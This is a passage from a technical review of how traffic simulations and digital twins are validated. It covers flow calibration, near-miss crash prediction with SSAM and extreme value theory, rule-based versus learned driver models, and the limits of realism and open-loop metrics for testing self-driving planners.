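The 38% may slightly understate the model's accuracy, though. The only public counts were daily averages, and a score based on daily totals is much stricter than one based on hourly flows. On a road with 10,000 vehicles a day, the daily score reaches 5 when the simulation is about 5% too high. The score for the average hourly flow on the same road reaches 5 when the simulation is about 26% too high. If Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo scored the daily totals, the 85% target was the wrong one to apply, because engineers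 normally use it with hourly flows. The model also missed the usual limit on another measure that doesn't have this problem. Its typical error was 38% of the average count (the same number by coincidence), and the usual limit is 30%.

Drivers' choice of route was the hardest thing to reproduce. The simulation had too little traffic on many of the roads with counters, and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo suggests that too many simulated drivers took back streets, bypassing the counters on main roads. Research on real drivers does not fully support the standard models' assumption that people choose the quickest route. Giving the simulated drivers a preference for major roads improved the results, which suggests that real drivers care about something besides travel time.

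The results also depended on how the simulation assigned routes. One method simulated the same day repeatedly, adjusting drivers' routes between runs until few could save time by switching. The other let drivers change route during the day in response to traffic. The second method did better on every measure and ran faster. Even so, the paper concludes that a twin that reproduces a city's traffic exactly is a long way off and probably impossible.

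### When the "real" road is a simulation

Checking a simulation requires real data to compare it with, and it isn't always clear whether a study has any. Wang, Fennell and colleagues (2025), in *A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks*, simulated 7 kilometres of Dublin's M50 motorway to estimate electric cars' energy use and petrol and diesel cars' emissions. They report 93.1% accuracy for average speed and 97.1% for average trip length. Their estimates were 0.8% to 2.4% too high for carbon dioxide and 1.0% to 5.4% too low for electric cars' power use.

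According to the paper's method section, the "physical twin" used as the baseline for the digital twin is also a simulation. Both run in SUMO, the simulator that the Geneva and Barcelona teams used. The physical twin represents the real motorway and has complete information from a dataset based on road sensors, while the digital twin uses assumptions for some details, such as which emission standard each car meets. Elsewhere, the paper describes the baseline as empirical sensor measurements from the M50. The safest reading is that sensor data shaped the baseline but the comparison was between two simulations.

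Researchers know everything about the traffic on a simulated motorway, including the emission standard of every car, which nobody knows on a real one. They can therefore remove one piece of information at a time and measure how much less accurate the emissions estimates become. The M50 results are decent evidence that estimating the mix of vehicles from national registration figures adds only a small error to total emissions, which is useful to a road authority with incomplete data.

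But the comparison can't reveal an error that both simulations share. If SUMO's simulated drivers brake too gently in both, their results will still match. An error in the emissions formula would also go undetected, because the M50's sensors (detectors in the road, cameras, a toll bridge and GPS units in some vehicles) don't measure exhaust. Both carbon dioxide figures are calculated with the same formula, so the small gap between them doesn't show how accurate the formula is.

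The digital twin's cars were consistently too slow, and Wang and colleagues suggest that SUMO's default settings make drivers too cautious. But if the physical twin used the same defaults, those settings can't explain a difference between the two. Either the physical twin's drivers had different settings, or something else caused the difference.

The Singapore forecasting test also used a simulated road, but its researchers generated the road with a different simulator from the one they were testing. That makes the test somewhat harder, because the two programs can model driving differently. A developer who builds a replica of a chatbot's deployment must also choose what to compare it against. If she checks her simulated users against conversations written by the same language model that simulates them, she will find good agreement but learn very little about real users.

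### Why a good match doesn't validate a what-if

People usually build traffic simulations to predict what would happen if they changed the road. A simulation can match every vehicle count from today's traffic and still get that prediction wrong.

One reason is that different settings can produce the same traffic. Imagine a motorway lane that carries 1,800 vehicles an hour when full, or one every 2 seconds. A fifth of them are trucks. An analyst can match the count in at least two ways:

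- In model A, every driver stays 2 seconds behind the vehicle in front.
- In model B, car drivers stay 1.8 seconds behind and truck drivers 2.8 seconds. The average is still 2 seconds, because 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 2.

Both models fit the count perfectly. If the road authority banned trucks at rush hour, the lane would still carry 1,800 vehicles an hour under model A, but 2,000 under model B. No number of counts from ordinary rush hours will show which model is right.

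Real simulators have far more settings than this, so the problem is worse. Analysts usually search for good values with a program that starts from a guess and keeps making changes that improve the match. It can get stuck on values that no small change would improve, even though better ones exist. A different search method or starting guess may therefore lead to different values, according to FHWA's review. Many combinations of values could also have met the targets for the model with 160 intersections, according to the same review.

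More detailed data can rule out some of these models. In the truck example, the analyst could film the lane and measure the gaps directly. She could also look for a day when the lane was full but only 5% of the vehicles were trucks, perhaps at the start of a holiday weekend. Model A predicts 1,800 vehicles an hour for that day and model B predicts 1,946, so a count from it would help her choose between them more than a year of counts from ordinary days.

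Recordings of individual vehicles can also show which settings go together. Drivers who accelerate hard may also follow closely, for instance. If the software picks each setting separately, it creates some drivers unlike anyone on the road. FHWA's review describes a study, based on recorded vehicle movements, in which simulations that kept the links between settings were closer to the real traffic than those that ignored them.

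Settings that match today's traffic may not hold after the change. Even if model B is correct now, car drivers will be able to see further ahead once the trucks are gone, and they might shorten their gaps to 1.6 seconds or lengthen them to 2. Nobody can measure those gaps before the ban. FHWA identifies this as a general weakness of current practice, in which analysts assume that settings tuned to present conditions will still hold in the future. The weakness is greatest when the change is meant to affect behaviour, such as a new speed limit, or brings in new kinds of driver, such as automated vehicles.

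FHWA's *Calibration Needs*, another chapter of the 2020 report, proposes that analysts keep libraries of settings from many places and conditions, with an estimate of how likely each set of values is. An analyst who wants to simulate a snowstorm could then borrow settings from roads where it has snowed. Researchers have already done something like this with data from four US metropolitan areas. They calculated the ratio between each setting's values in bad and normal weather, and using these ratios made their model more realistic.

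The analyst would then run the simulation with many plausible combinations of settings and report the range of results. For the truck ban, the two models would give a forecast of 1,800 to 2,000 vehicles an hour. The range would be wider if drivers might change how closely they follow. If the ban is worth having only above 1,900, the forecast is too uncertain to settle the decision, and the authority knows that it needs better data or a trial. A single forecast from whichever model the analyst tuned first would have hidden that uncertainty. But a library can't help much with a change that nobody has tried anywhere, because it has no examples of how people respond.

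Even a digital twin that retunes itself using live data can adapt to new behaviour only after that behaviour has appeared on the road. FHWA's review warns that such models can only react, which makes their advice less effective in situations that the past data did not include. An operator choosing between two responses to an unfamiliar emergency needs to know beforehand how drivers would react to each.

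## Does a simulation that matches traffic flow also predict crashes?

A town choosing between two designs for a junction wants to know which will have fewer crashes and which will have shorter queues. There are no crash records to compare, because nobody has driven on either design. Engineers can't just count crashes in a simulation either, because rule-based driver models keep their cars a safe distance apart. When simulated cars do collide, it is usually because a shortcut in the software let one drive through another.

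Engineers therefore count traffic conflicts, which are near misses in which two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Counting conflicts in a simulation is useful only if places with more conflicts also have more crashes and simulated drivers get into conflicts in roughly the way real drivers do.

### Near misses in place of crashes

Conflicts are useful on existing roads too, because crashes at any one place are rare. Suppose a junction averages one crash a year, the town changes the signals, and only one crash happens in the next three years. The drop could be due to chance, because a junction whose crash rate had not changed would have one crash or none in about a fifth of three-year periods.

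Conflicts are far more common than crashes. The Federal Highway Administration's 2008 research summary, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, gives a ratio of about 20,000 simulated conflicts to each real crash. Observers have counted conflicts at the roadside since the late 1960s, but *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a paper on hard braking as a sign of dangerous roads, still treats it as an open question whether such measures represent crash risk.

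Some definitions of a conflict require a driver to brake or swerve. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* that many crashes happen without either, and that drivers often brake when there is no danger. Definitions based on how close cars come to colliding avoid both problems. They also suit simulations, where the position and speed of every car are known exactly.

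The usual measure of closeness is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. For one car following another,

time to collision = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

If a car doing 15 metres a second is 20 metres behind one doing 5, the gap closes at 10 metres a second and the time to collision is 2 seconds. Researchers often count anything up to 1.5 seconds as a conflict, but Xu and colleagues use 3 seconds. This example would count as a conflict only under the longer threshold, so conflict counts are hard to compare between studies that use different thresholds.

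### SSAM at 83 junctions

SSAM is free software that reads the movements of simulated vehicles, about ten times a second, and lists the conflicts. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) reports the largest test of it. The team modelled 83 four-way junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia, Canada, in VISSIM, a commercial simulator. They simulated one morning rush hour at each junction five times, counted the conflicts, and compared the counts with crashes in insurance records.

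The junctions with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes. The rank correlation was 0.463, where 1 means that ranking the junctions by conflicts or by crashes gives the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. A model that predicted crashes from conflicts had an R² of 0.41, which the team considered typical of crash-prediction models for city junctions.

Then the team tried leaving out the simulation. Ranking the same junctions by how many vehicles used them each day gave a correlation of 0.788. A formula with only two inputs, the daily traffic on the bigger road and on the smaller one, had an R² of 0.68:

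crashes a year = 0.000000776 × (smaller road's traffic)^0.740 × (bigger road's traffic)^0.963

The formula predicts between 14 and 15 crashes a year for a junction where 30,000 vehicles a day use one road and 10,000 use the other. It needs only those two traffic counts, yet it gives a better forecast than the simulation did.

The comparison put SSAM at a slight disadvantage, because the team simulated only the morning peak and crashes happen at all hours. But conflicts and crashes both increase with traffic, so some correlation was almost inevitable. The simulation would be more valuable if it could identify junctions that are more dangerous than their traffic would suggest, such as one with a badly placed turning lane. The team identified 20 junctions with unusually many crashes for their traffic and 12 with unusually many simulated conflicts. Only one junction was on both lists, whereas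 12 junctions picked at random would have included about three of the 20. The team warns that its statistical method was not well suited to this comparison. Even so, these results give no sign that the simulation could predict danger beyond what traffic volume alone would suggest.

The simulation did worst on crossing conflicts, such as a car turning left into the path of oncoming traffic. These made up 0.2% of the simulated conflicts, while crossing crashes made up about 20% of the real crashes. The team probably caused part of this gap by adding rules about who must give way, which they did because simulated cars kept driving through each other in the middle of junctions. At one junction, 16 extra rules cut the simulated crashes from 27 to 6, but also cut the crossing conflicts from 22 to 4. Real drivers crash while turning because they misjudge a gap or ignore a signal, and the extra rules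 made simulated drivers more careful than real ones.

### Same junction, different simulators

The conflict count also depends heavily on which simulator the engineer uses. The Federal Highway Administration team built the same US junctions in four simulators, with the same layouts and traffic volumes and mostly default driver settings. The table shows the number of conflicts in a single run of the morning rush hour at two junctions.

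| Simulator | Junction in Atlanta | Junction in Grand Rapids |
|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 59 |
| Aimsun | 271 | 128 |
| Paramics | 427 | 46 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 138 |

Besides producing different totals, the simulators did not reliably rank the two junctions in the right order. The Atlanta junction had about 1.4 times as many simulated conflicts as the Grand Rapids one in VISSIM and nearly 16 times as many in TEXAS, but Grand Rapids had slightly more actual crashes, at 33 a year against about 28. In the afternoon rush hour, two of the simulators produced more conflicts at Grand Rapids and two still produced more at Atlanta.

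Changing the drivers' settings within one simulator can have as large an effect. In *Calibrating Driver Aggression Parameters in Microscopic Simulation Using Safety-Surrogate Measures* (2025), Hong and Abbas ran a model of roads in Blacksburg, Virginia, 84 times with different combinations of 11 settings. In the 11 runs they report, rear-end conflicts range from 34 to 2,492. Some settings were extreme, including drivers with no braking, so a sensible engineer would get a narrower range.

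Hong and Abbas then used a statistical model of the 84 runs to find a combination of settings that came within three conflicts of each target number. This is good calibration, but with 11 settings and only three targets, many other combinations would probably have done as well. In *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues suggest a deeper problem, that the common simulators were made for studying traffic flow and lack some parts that safety work needs.

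### Five junctions in Leeds

If the problem is that rule-based simulated drivers don't behave like people near a collision, simulated drivers trained on recordings of real traffic might do better. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested this in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, using five four-way junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England.

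Their rule-based drivers followed the Wiedemann model, a standard set of driving rules, with SUMO's default settings. Their learned drivers came from Control-ITRA, a neural network that the company Inverted AI trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The team simulated the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. five times at each junction with each model. The learned model works best for 20 seconds or less, so they ran it in ten-second pieces, and each simulated hour took about ten hours to compute.

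Both models passed the usual check on flow, with GEH scores below 5 for hourly traffic at every junction. An engineer who looked only at the counts would have accepted either model.

The driving itself was very different. The rule-based cars followed almost identical paths through a junction, while the paths of the learned ones varied a little, as human drivers' do. The learned model's times to collision were also closer to published measurements from real junctions. Its one conspicuous fault was that its cars never went faster than 10 metres a second, or about 22 miles an hour.

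Cars at a junction meet at all angles, so the team needed a version of time to collision that works in two dimensions. From each corner of one car, they drew a line in the direction that car was moving relative to the other, and measured the distance along the line to the other car. They did the same from the second car's corners, then divided the shortest distance by the cars' relative speed.

### Extrapolating from near misses

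Researchers use extreme value theory to estimate the number of crashes from near misses, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains. This branch of statistics estimates the chance of an event more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In traffic, the data are near misses and the extreme event is a crash, in which the time to collision reaches zero.

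Liu and colleagues took the shortest time to collision in each conflict and put a minus sign in front of it, so that larger numbers mean more danger and a crash is at 0 or above. They then chose a threshold, u, and kept only the conflicts beyond it. With a threshold of −1.5, for example, they kept those that came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. If the threshold is high enough, the amounts by which conflicts exceed it should follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution, and the chance that one of these conflicts is a crash is

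R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ (sigma), describes how spread out the conflicts are beyond the threshold, and the shape, ξ (xi), describes how quickly they become rarer towards the extreme. If the shape is negative, the curve ends at u − σ/ξ, and anything beyond that point has zero probability. To get crashes per year, the team multiplied R by the number of hours in a year and divided by the number of hours simulated.

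The method can go badly wrong, as it did at the junction labelled site c. When the team combined the learned model's conflicts from all five runs there, the best fit had a threshold of −1.50, a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33. The curve therefore stops at −1.50 + 0.42/0.33, or about −0.23, which would mean that two cars at this junction can get no closer than 0.23 seconds to a collision. This fit makes a crash impossible, but the police recorded two there between 2021 and 2023.

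Small changes in the shape greatly change the predicted number of crashes. If the shape had been −0.25, the curve would have stopped at 0.18, just past the point of collision, and the team's formula would have given about 0.23 crashes a year, a believable figure for this junction. In the five separate runs at site c, the estimated shape ranged from −0.42 to −0.04, so the data were not enough to determine whether crashes there were impossible or fairly common.

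### The predictions

The team fitted the curve to each of the five runs separately and averaged the five predictions. They also fitted it once to the pooled conflicts from all five runs. They counted a prediction as a hit if it fell inside the 95% confidence interval for the junction's real crash rate, which is roughly the range of rates that could plausibly have produced the police record.

The learned model scored hits at all five junctions when fitted run by run and at three when pooled. The table lists the results for four of the junctions in crashes per year. At the fifth, site a, the police recorded one crash a year and both predictions were hits.

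| Site | Recorded | 95% interval | Learned model, run by run | Learned model, pooled | Learned model's own crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08 to 2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15 to 5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01 to 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The rule-based model had no hits with either method. At four junctions the shape parameter was below −1, where the usual fitting method fails, and at site c the model predicted zero crashes. Its near misses clustered at particular times to collision instead of thinning out smoothly, perhaps because the cars all drove so alike. The team repeated the work with the Intelligent Driver Model, another common rule-based model, and every prediction was again zero or invalid.

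Earlier researchers had successfully predicted crashes with the Wiedemann model and extreme value theory. Liu and colleagues point out that those researchers first tuned the model to recordings of cars at the junctions they were studying, whereas the Leeds team deliberately used the default settings. The team had a good reason, since nobody can record cars at a junction that hasn't been built. But their result is therefore evidence against untuned rule-based models, and a tuned one might still work well for a town that wants to improve an existing junction.

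The last column of the table shows the result of counting the learned model's crashes directly, without the statistics. At site c its cars crashed once in five simulated hours, which scales up to 1,752 crashes a year. At site d they crashed 27 times. With only five hours of simulation, this method cannot predict any rate between zero and 1,752 crashes a year. Simulating more hours would fix that, but it would not explain the 27 crashes at site d, which are far too many to be chance at a junction with fewer than three a year. Liu and colleagues think the training data contained too few crashes for the model to learn how people cause them. The data contained plenty of near misses, and the model's simulated near misses were much more useful than its simulated crashes.

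### How much the Leeds result is worth

Five out of five is weak evidence that the simulation predicts crashes, because guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would have given the same score. The intervals are very wide because the police recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years. At site c, the top of the interval is about 30 times the bottom.

The average errors are not much more persuasive. The learned model was off by 0.61 crashes a year when fitted run by run and by 0.56 when pooled, while guessing one crash a year at every junction would have been off by about 0.53. That guess uses hindsight about how dangerous these junctions are, and the learned model had no crash data from Leeds. With both fitting methods, the model also correctly identified site d as the most dangerous junction, which a single guess for all the junctions can't do, though it had a one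 in five chance of doing so by luck. Liu and colleagues don't report how well traffic volume alone would have predicted the crashes. Given the Canadian results, that would be the most useful comparison to add.

The rule-based model's published error of 0.67 comes entirely from site c, because the team excluded the four invalid predictions. That error is nearly as low as the learned model's, but it would have been 1.13 if the team had counted the invalid predictions as zero.

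Scaling the results up to a year also causes problems. The team simulated the morning rush hour and multiplied as if all 8,760 hours in the year were like it, which should make the predictions too high. But the paper's formula also appears to make them too low, because it leaves out the number of serious conflicts. R is the chance that one serious conflict is a crash, so the expected number of crashes should depend on both. At site d, the pooled figures imply that roughly one serious conflict in 300 is a crash. At that rate, even 20 serious conflicts in the five simulated hours would mean more than 100 crashes a year, but the published prediction is 2.11.

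If the team did leave that number out, the close match to the police records is partly a coincidence. The contrast between the two driver models would still hold, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The Leeds study is therefore decent evidence that learned drivers produce near misses that are usable for statistical analysis and that untuned rule-based drivers don't. It is weak evidence that anyone can yet forecast the number of crashes at a junction.

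### Why the flow check missed the difference

The GEH scores did not reveal any of this because they measure how well flow matches, and the few drivers who account for crashes have little effect on flow. As in the truck example, very different drivers can produce the same count. Suppose that 95% of drivers in a full motorway lane stay about 2.08 seconds behind the vehicle in front and the other 5% stay half a second behind. The lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, the same as if everyone stayed 2 seconds behind, but 90 drivers an hour would probably hit the car in front if it braked hard.

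Researchers still use flow checks to support work on safety. Xu and colleagues built a digital twin of a highway in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, checked its vehicle counts against FHWA's 2019 criteria, and used it to study times to collision on wet roads and in poor visibility. They added a detailed simulation of tyres and brakes, which ordinary traffic simulators lack, and found that a car might crash at one of the traffic lights when the road was slippery. That warning is worth taking seriously because of the tyre and brake simulation. The check on vehicle counts gives it almost no further support, because counts don't show how often real drivers approach those lights too fast to stop.

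A better check for a traffic simulation is to film a real junction, measure the near misses, and compare them with the simulated ones. Software can now extract vehicle movements from video, so this takes much less work than it did when observers had to watch from the roadside. For a junction that doesn't exist yet, the engineer would have to rely on a driver model that had passed this test at many similar junctions without being retuned for each one.

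## What breaks when the simulated behaviour is learned?

The car-following equations in rule-based driver models describe behaviour, not physics, though people often call these models "physics-based" to contrast them with learned ones. Physics limits how hard a car can brake on a wet road, but staying 1.6 seconds behind the next car is a habit that varies from place to place and can change. Neural networks describe behaviour too, but an engineer can read only the rule-based models.

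### A driver in one equation

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap in front of it and how fast that gap is closing. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, use this version:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v∆v / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap, ∆v is the closing speed, and s* is the gap the driver wants. The other symbols are parameters, each with a plain meaning.

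| Parameter | Meaning | Value for German motorways |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Speed on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| T | Time headway, the seconds a driver stays behind the car in front | 1.6 s |
| s₀ | Gap in standing traffic | About 2 m |
| a | Everyday acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |

In dense traffic at 10 metres a second, a driver wants a gap of 2 + 10 × 1.6 = 18 metres, and the car settles at about that distance. If the car in front suddenly drops to 5 metres a second, the last term adds about 23 metres to the gap the driver wants, and the equation makes the car brake at about 3 m/s².

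An engineer can measure the time headway with a camera by subtracting 2 metres from the gap and dividing by the speed. If drivers on another road leave 14 metres at the same speed, their headway is 1.2 seconds, and she changes only that number. Similarly, Treiber and colleagues reproduced several kinds of jam found in data from four stretches of German motorway by varying only the headway along the road, although the match was qualitative.

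A neural network has no time headway parameter to adjust, so if drivers start following more closely, the developer has to collect new recordings and retrain it.

### What the equation misses

Developers accept this because people vary more than the rules allow. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, conclude that rule-based models capture important features of traffic as a whole but struggle to reproduce differences between individual drivers. An IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead of it and never moves sideways to let someone past.

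In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives and a driving test based on them. They simulated eight seconds of traffic in difficult scenes and compared it with the recordings.

| Measure | Recorded traffic | IDM | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of paths (higher is more varied) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Mismatch with recorded times to collision (0 is perfect) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
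| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions with the tested car | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

The learned traffic was closer to the recordings on every measure, even where the rule-based traffic looked better behaved. For example, no IDM car left the road, but some recorded vehicles did, at least according to the map. This fits the Leeds study, in which learned drivers had more realistic near misses than rule-based ones.

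### Recordings that cannot react

A developer can also get the variety of human driving by replaying recorded traffic, a method called log replay. It works until the tested car does something that the car in the recording didn't. Suppose the original car drove through a yellow light with another car 20 metres behind. If the tested car stops instead, the recorded car behind drives into it, and the simulation records a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

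Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, show how much the safety of a recorded drive depends on the traffic around it. They took 3,888 scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo and made the tested car repeat its human driver's recorded movements. The car collided in 0.1% of scenes with the recorded traffic around it, and in 17.6% when IDM cars replaced that traffic, although its own movements were the same. The IDM probably caused some of those crashes, but many would have happened with any traffic that departed from the recording.

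Learned traffic can also fail to react to other vehicles. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) first let learned models control every vehicle in a scene, then forced one car to repeat its recorded drive. In one scene, that car stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind ran into it. The team counted a model as confused in a scene if replaying the one car's recorded drive lowered the model's realism score by more than 0.05. Across 4,393 scenes, two of the models, TrafficBots and GUMP, were confused in 16.7% and 35.6% of scenes respectively, even though GUMP had the better realism score when it controlled every vehicle.

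A third model, SMART, was confused in only 0.6% of scenes. The team attributes this to SMART having trained only on recordings, whereas the other two models trained while controlling all the cars and so never encountered one they didn't control. Testing new driving software requires simulated traffic that can handle such a car, and scoring the traffic on its own doesn't measure that ability.

### Small errors that compound

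A network that imitates recordings of human drivers learns only from situations those drivers got into. If its simulated car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the recordings contain few examples of that position, so the network's next prediction is likely to be worse and the car may drift further. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes this build-up of errors as a main weakness of traffic models that only imitate.

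Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad it can get. Suppose that at each step the network has a probability ε (epsilon) of choosing differently from the human, measured in situations from the human's own driving. Suppose also that each step in a bad situation costs at most 1. Over n steps, the network's expected cost exceeds the human's by at most

εn²

In the worst case, the network never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at the first step spoils all n steps, a mistake at the second spoils n − 1, and so on, so the average number of spoiled steps is at most ε × n(n + 1)/2, which is about half the bound. With an error rate of one in a thousand and ten steps a second, eight seconds of driving would have up to 3.2 spoiled steps on average, and sixteen seconds would have up to 12.9, roughly four times as many.

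The bound describes the worst case, and a network that can recover from its mistakes does much better. If it got back on course within five steps of each mistake, the averages would be at most 0.4 and 0.8, so doubling the time would only double them. The bound also assumes that the error rate was measured on the same kind of roads. The argument isn't specific to cars. A simulated chatbot user trained on recorded conversations could drift in the same way over a long exchange.

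In Zhou and colleagues' results, the car reached its destination in 38% of scenes when their network planned a path once and the car followed it. The rate fell to 15% when the network planned again every tenth of a second, starting from wherever its last step had left the car. Adding a controller that smoothed the car's movements over the next second damped the errors and raised the rate to 51%.

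### Causes missing from the recording

Most driving datasets come from sensors on one car, and these miss some of what other drivers can see. If a van brakes for a cyclist hidden from the recording car, the data contain the braking but not the cyclist. A network trained on enough of these scenes may learn that vans sometimes stop for no reason, or that they stop because of something irrelevant that was in view.

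In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) think this explains much of the odd behaviour of learned traffic. In their tests, about 15% of scenes from three leading learned simulators contained a collision, against 5.2% of the recorded scenes. Some of the recorded collisions are presumably measurement errors, since few real scenes include a crash. But compounding errors could also cause the simulated collisions, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

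*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) offers better evidence. It sorts nuPlan scenes by how much of the traffic was hidden from the recording car. In the scenes with the most hidden traffic, a model trained only on vehicles' paths had a collision rate of 58%. Adding laser scans, which gave a similar model data on walls and blind corners, cut the rate to 43%. The full system, which also predicts how the scans will change, cut it to 15%. The scans can show why a driver might slow down at a blind corner, even though they can't reveal a hidden cyclist.

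A related mistake is to learn from the car's own recent movement instead of from the road. A car that has been going straight for the last second usually continues straight, so a network can predict most recordings well by continuing the line. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by keeping the first second of each scene and changing the destination so that, for example, a car that had gone straight now had to turn left. The network reached its destination on 31% of these 9,096 new tasks, compared with 51% of the originals. The real drop is probably larger, because on the new tasks the team picked whichever of the network's proposed paths ended nearest the goal. Without that help, the network reached its destination 21% of the time.

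These tasks were ordinary turns and lane changes on roads like those in the training data, except that each combined a familiar start with an unfamiliar ending. Adding reinforcement learning, which let the network practise in simulation, raised the success rate to 50%, but collisions also increased, and the share of runs that ended off the road rose from 9% to 27%.

### Scoring realism

The main public contest for learned traffic simulators is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that, for each vehicle, the scorer divides a feature such as speed into 20 bins and counts how often the simulated speeds fall into each. It then looks up the frequencies for the bins that contain the real vehicle's speeds.

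Suppose the simulated car is in one speed bin half the time and in the next bin a quarter of the time. If the real car was in the first bin at one moment and the second at another, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. The scorer takes their geometric mean, which is about 0.35. It does the same for other features, including acceleration, distance to other vehicles, time to collision and distance to the edge of the road, then takes a weighted sum of the results.

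The combined score therefore measures how much probability the simulator gave to what really happened, one feature at a time. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers are unpredictable and its 32 versions should differ from each other, so a score of 0.79 doesn't mean the traffic is 79% realistic.

The best models now have almost the same scores. Ahmadi and colleagues list their own model at 0.7867 and the next two within about 0.001 of it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list theirs at 0.7865, but Ahmadi's at 0.7857. The two papers' scores for Ahmadi's model differ by more than the gap between first and second place, so the order at the top means very little. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores may be levelling off partly because of faults in the metric.

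A simulator can also score higher while driving worse. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to steer a simulator away from collisions and other abnormal behaviour. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the Waymo score dropped from 0.765 to 0.719. They argue that the score rewards copying the recordings, including braking whose cause is missing from the simulator's input. Their argument is reasonable, but the part of the score for speed and acceleration fell by about a quarter, so the safer traffic had probably also become less realistic.

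### Close to the recording, but badly driven

Developers often test driving software in open loop by measuring the average distance between the path it plans and the path the human took. This measure is easy to compute, but it can rank planners in the wrong order. Suppose one planner copies the human's path but half a metre further to the right, where there are parked cars, and another starts a second late and stays ten metres behind. The first planner has a much smaller error even though it hits a parked car.

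*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between open-loop error and driving quality in closed-loop simulation. It compared only seven methods, but *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found almost no correlation across a broad range of planners on nuPlan. In nuPlan's 2023 competition, the planner that came first in open loop did badly in closed loop. On another dataset, a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results.

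Some open-loop tests predict closed-loop results better than others. In the seven-method comparison, how far a planner got along its route was the best single predictor of closed-loop success. The method in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* adds synthetic views to the recorded ones, and its scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results. Open-loop tests go wrong mainly when they treat the recorded path as the only right answer. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this mistake because it grades the content of the new reply, not its similarity to the old one.

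### New traffic, new rankings

Driving software may score differently in learned traffic than in rule-based traffic if the two behave differently. Peng and colleagues tested eight planners in both. In their learned version, a neural network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table gives scores on the harder of two sets of scenes. Each score is out of 100 and combines safety, comfort and progress.

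| Planner | Type | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules plus learning | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.8 | 46.1 |
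| Human's recorded drive, replayed | – | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Hybrid fell from first place to third, and PlanTF rose from fifth to second, so a company choosing between them would have chosen differently in each simulator. On the other set, a random selection of scenes, several scores moved by five points or more but the order stayed the same. The choice of traffic seems to matter most in the difficult scenes, where a planner has to deal with other drivers.

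Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had been benefiting from unrealistically simple traffic, and that learned planners improve when the traffic is more realistic. RasterModel is an exception, a learned planner whose score fell on both sets. The replayed human drive in the last row of the table gained 17 points, which suggests another explanation. A replay can't react to anything, so it does well only if the surrounding traffic stays close to the recording. Planners that learned by imitating recordings may have gained partly for the same reason. Deciding between the two explanations would take road tests of the same planners, which the study doesn't include.

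Collision figures for learned traffic are also hard to compare between papers. Peng and colleagues, who based their traffic on a model called Nexus, report that Nexus had a 1.75% collision rate with the tested car. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report 34.5% for Nexus around a car driven by a rule-based planner. The tests used different planners and probably counted collisions differently, and Peng and colleagues left many of the vehicles on their recorded paths.

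### From the simulator to the road

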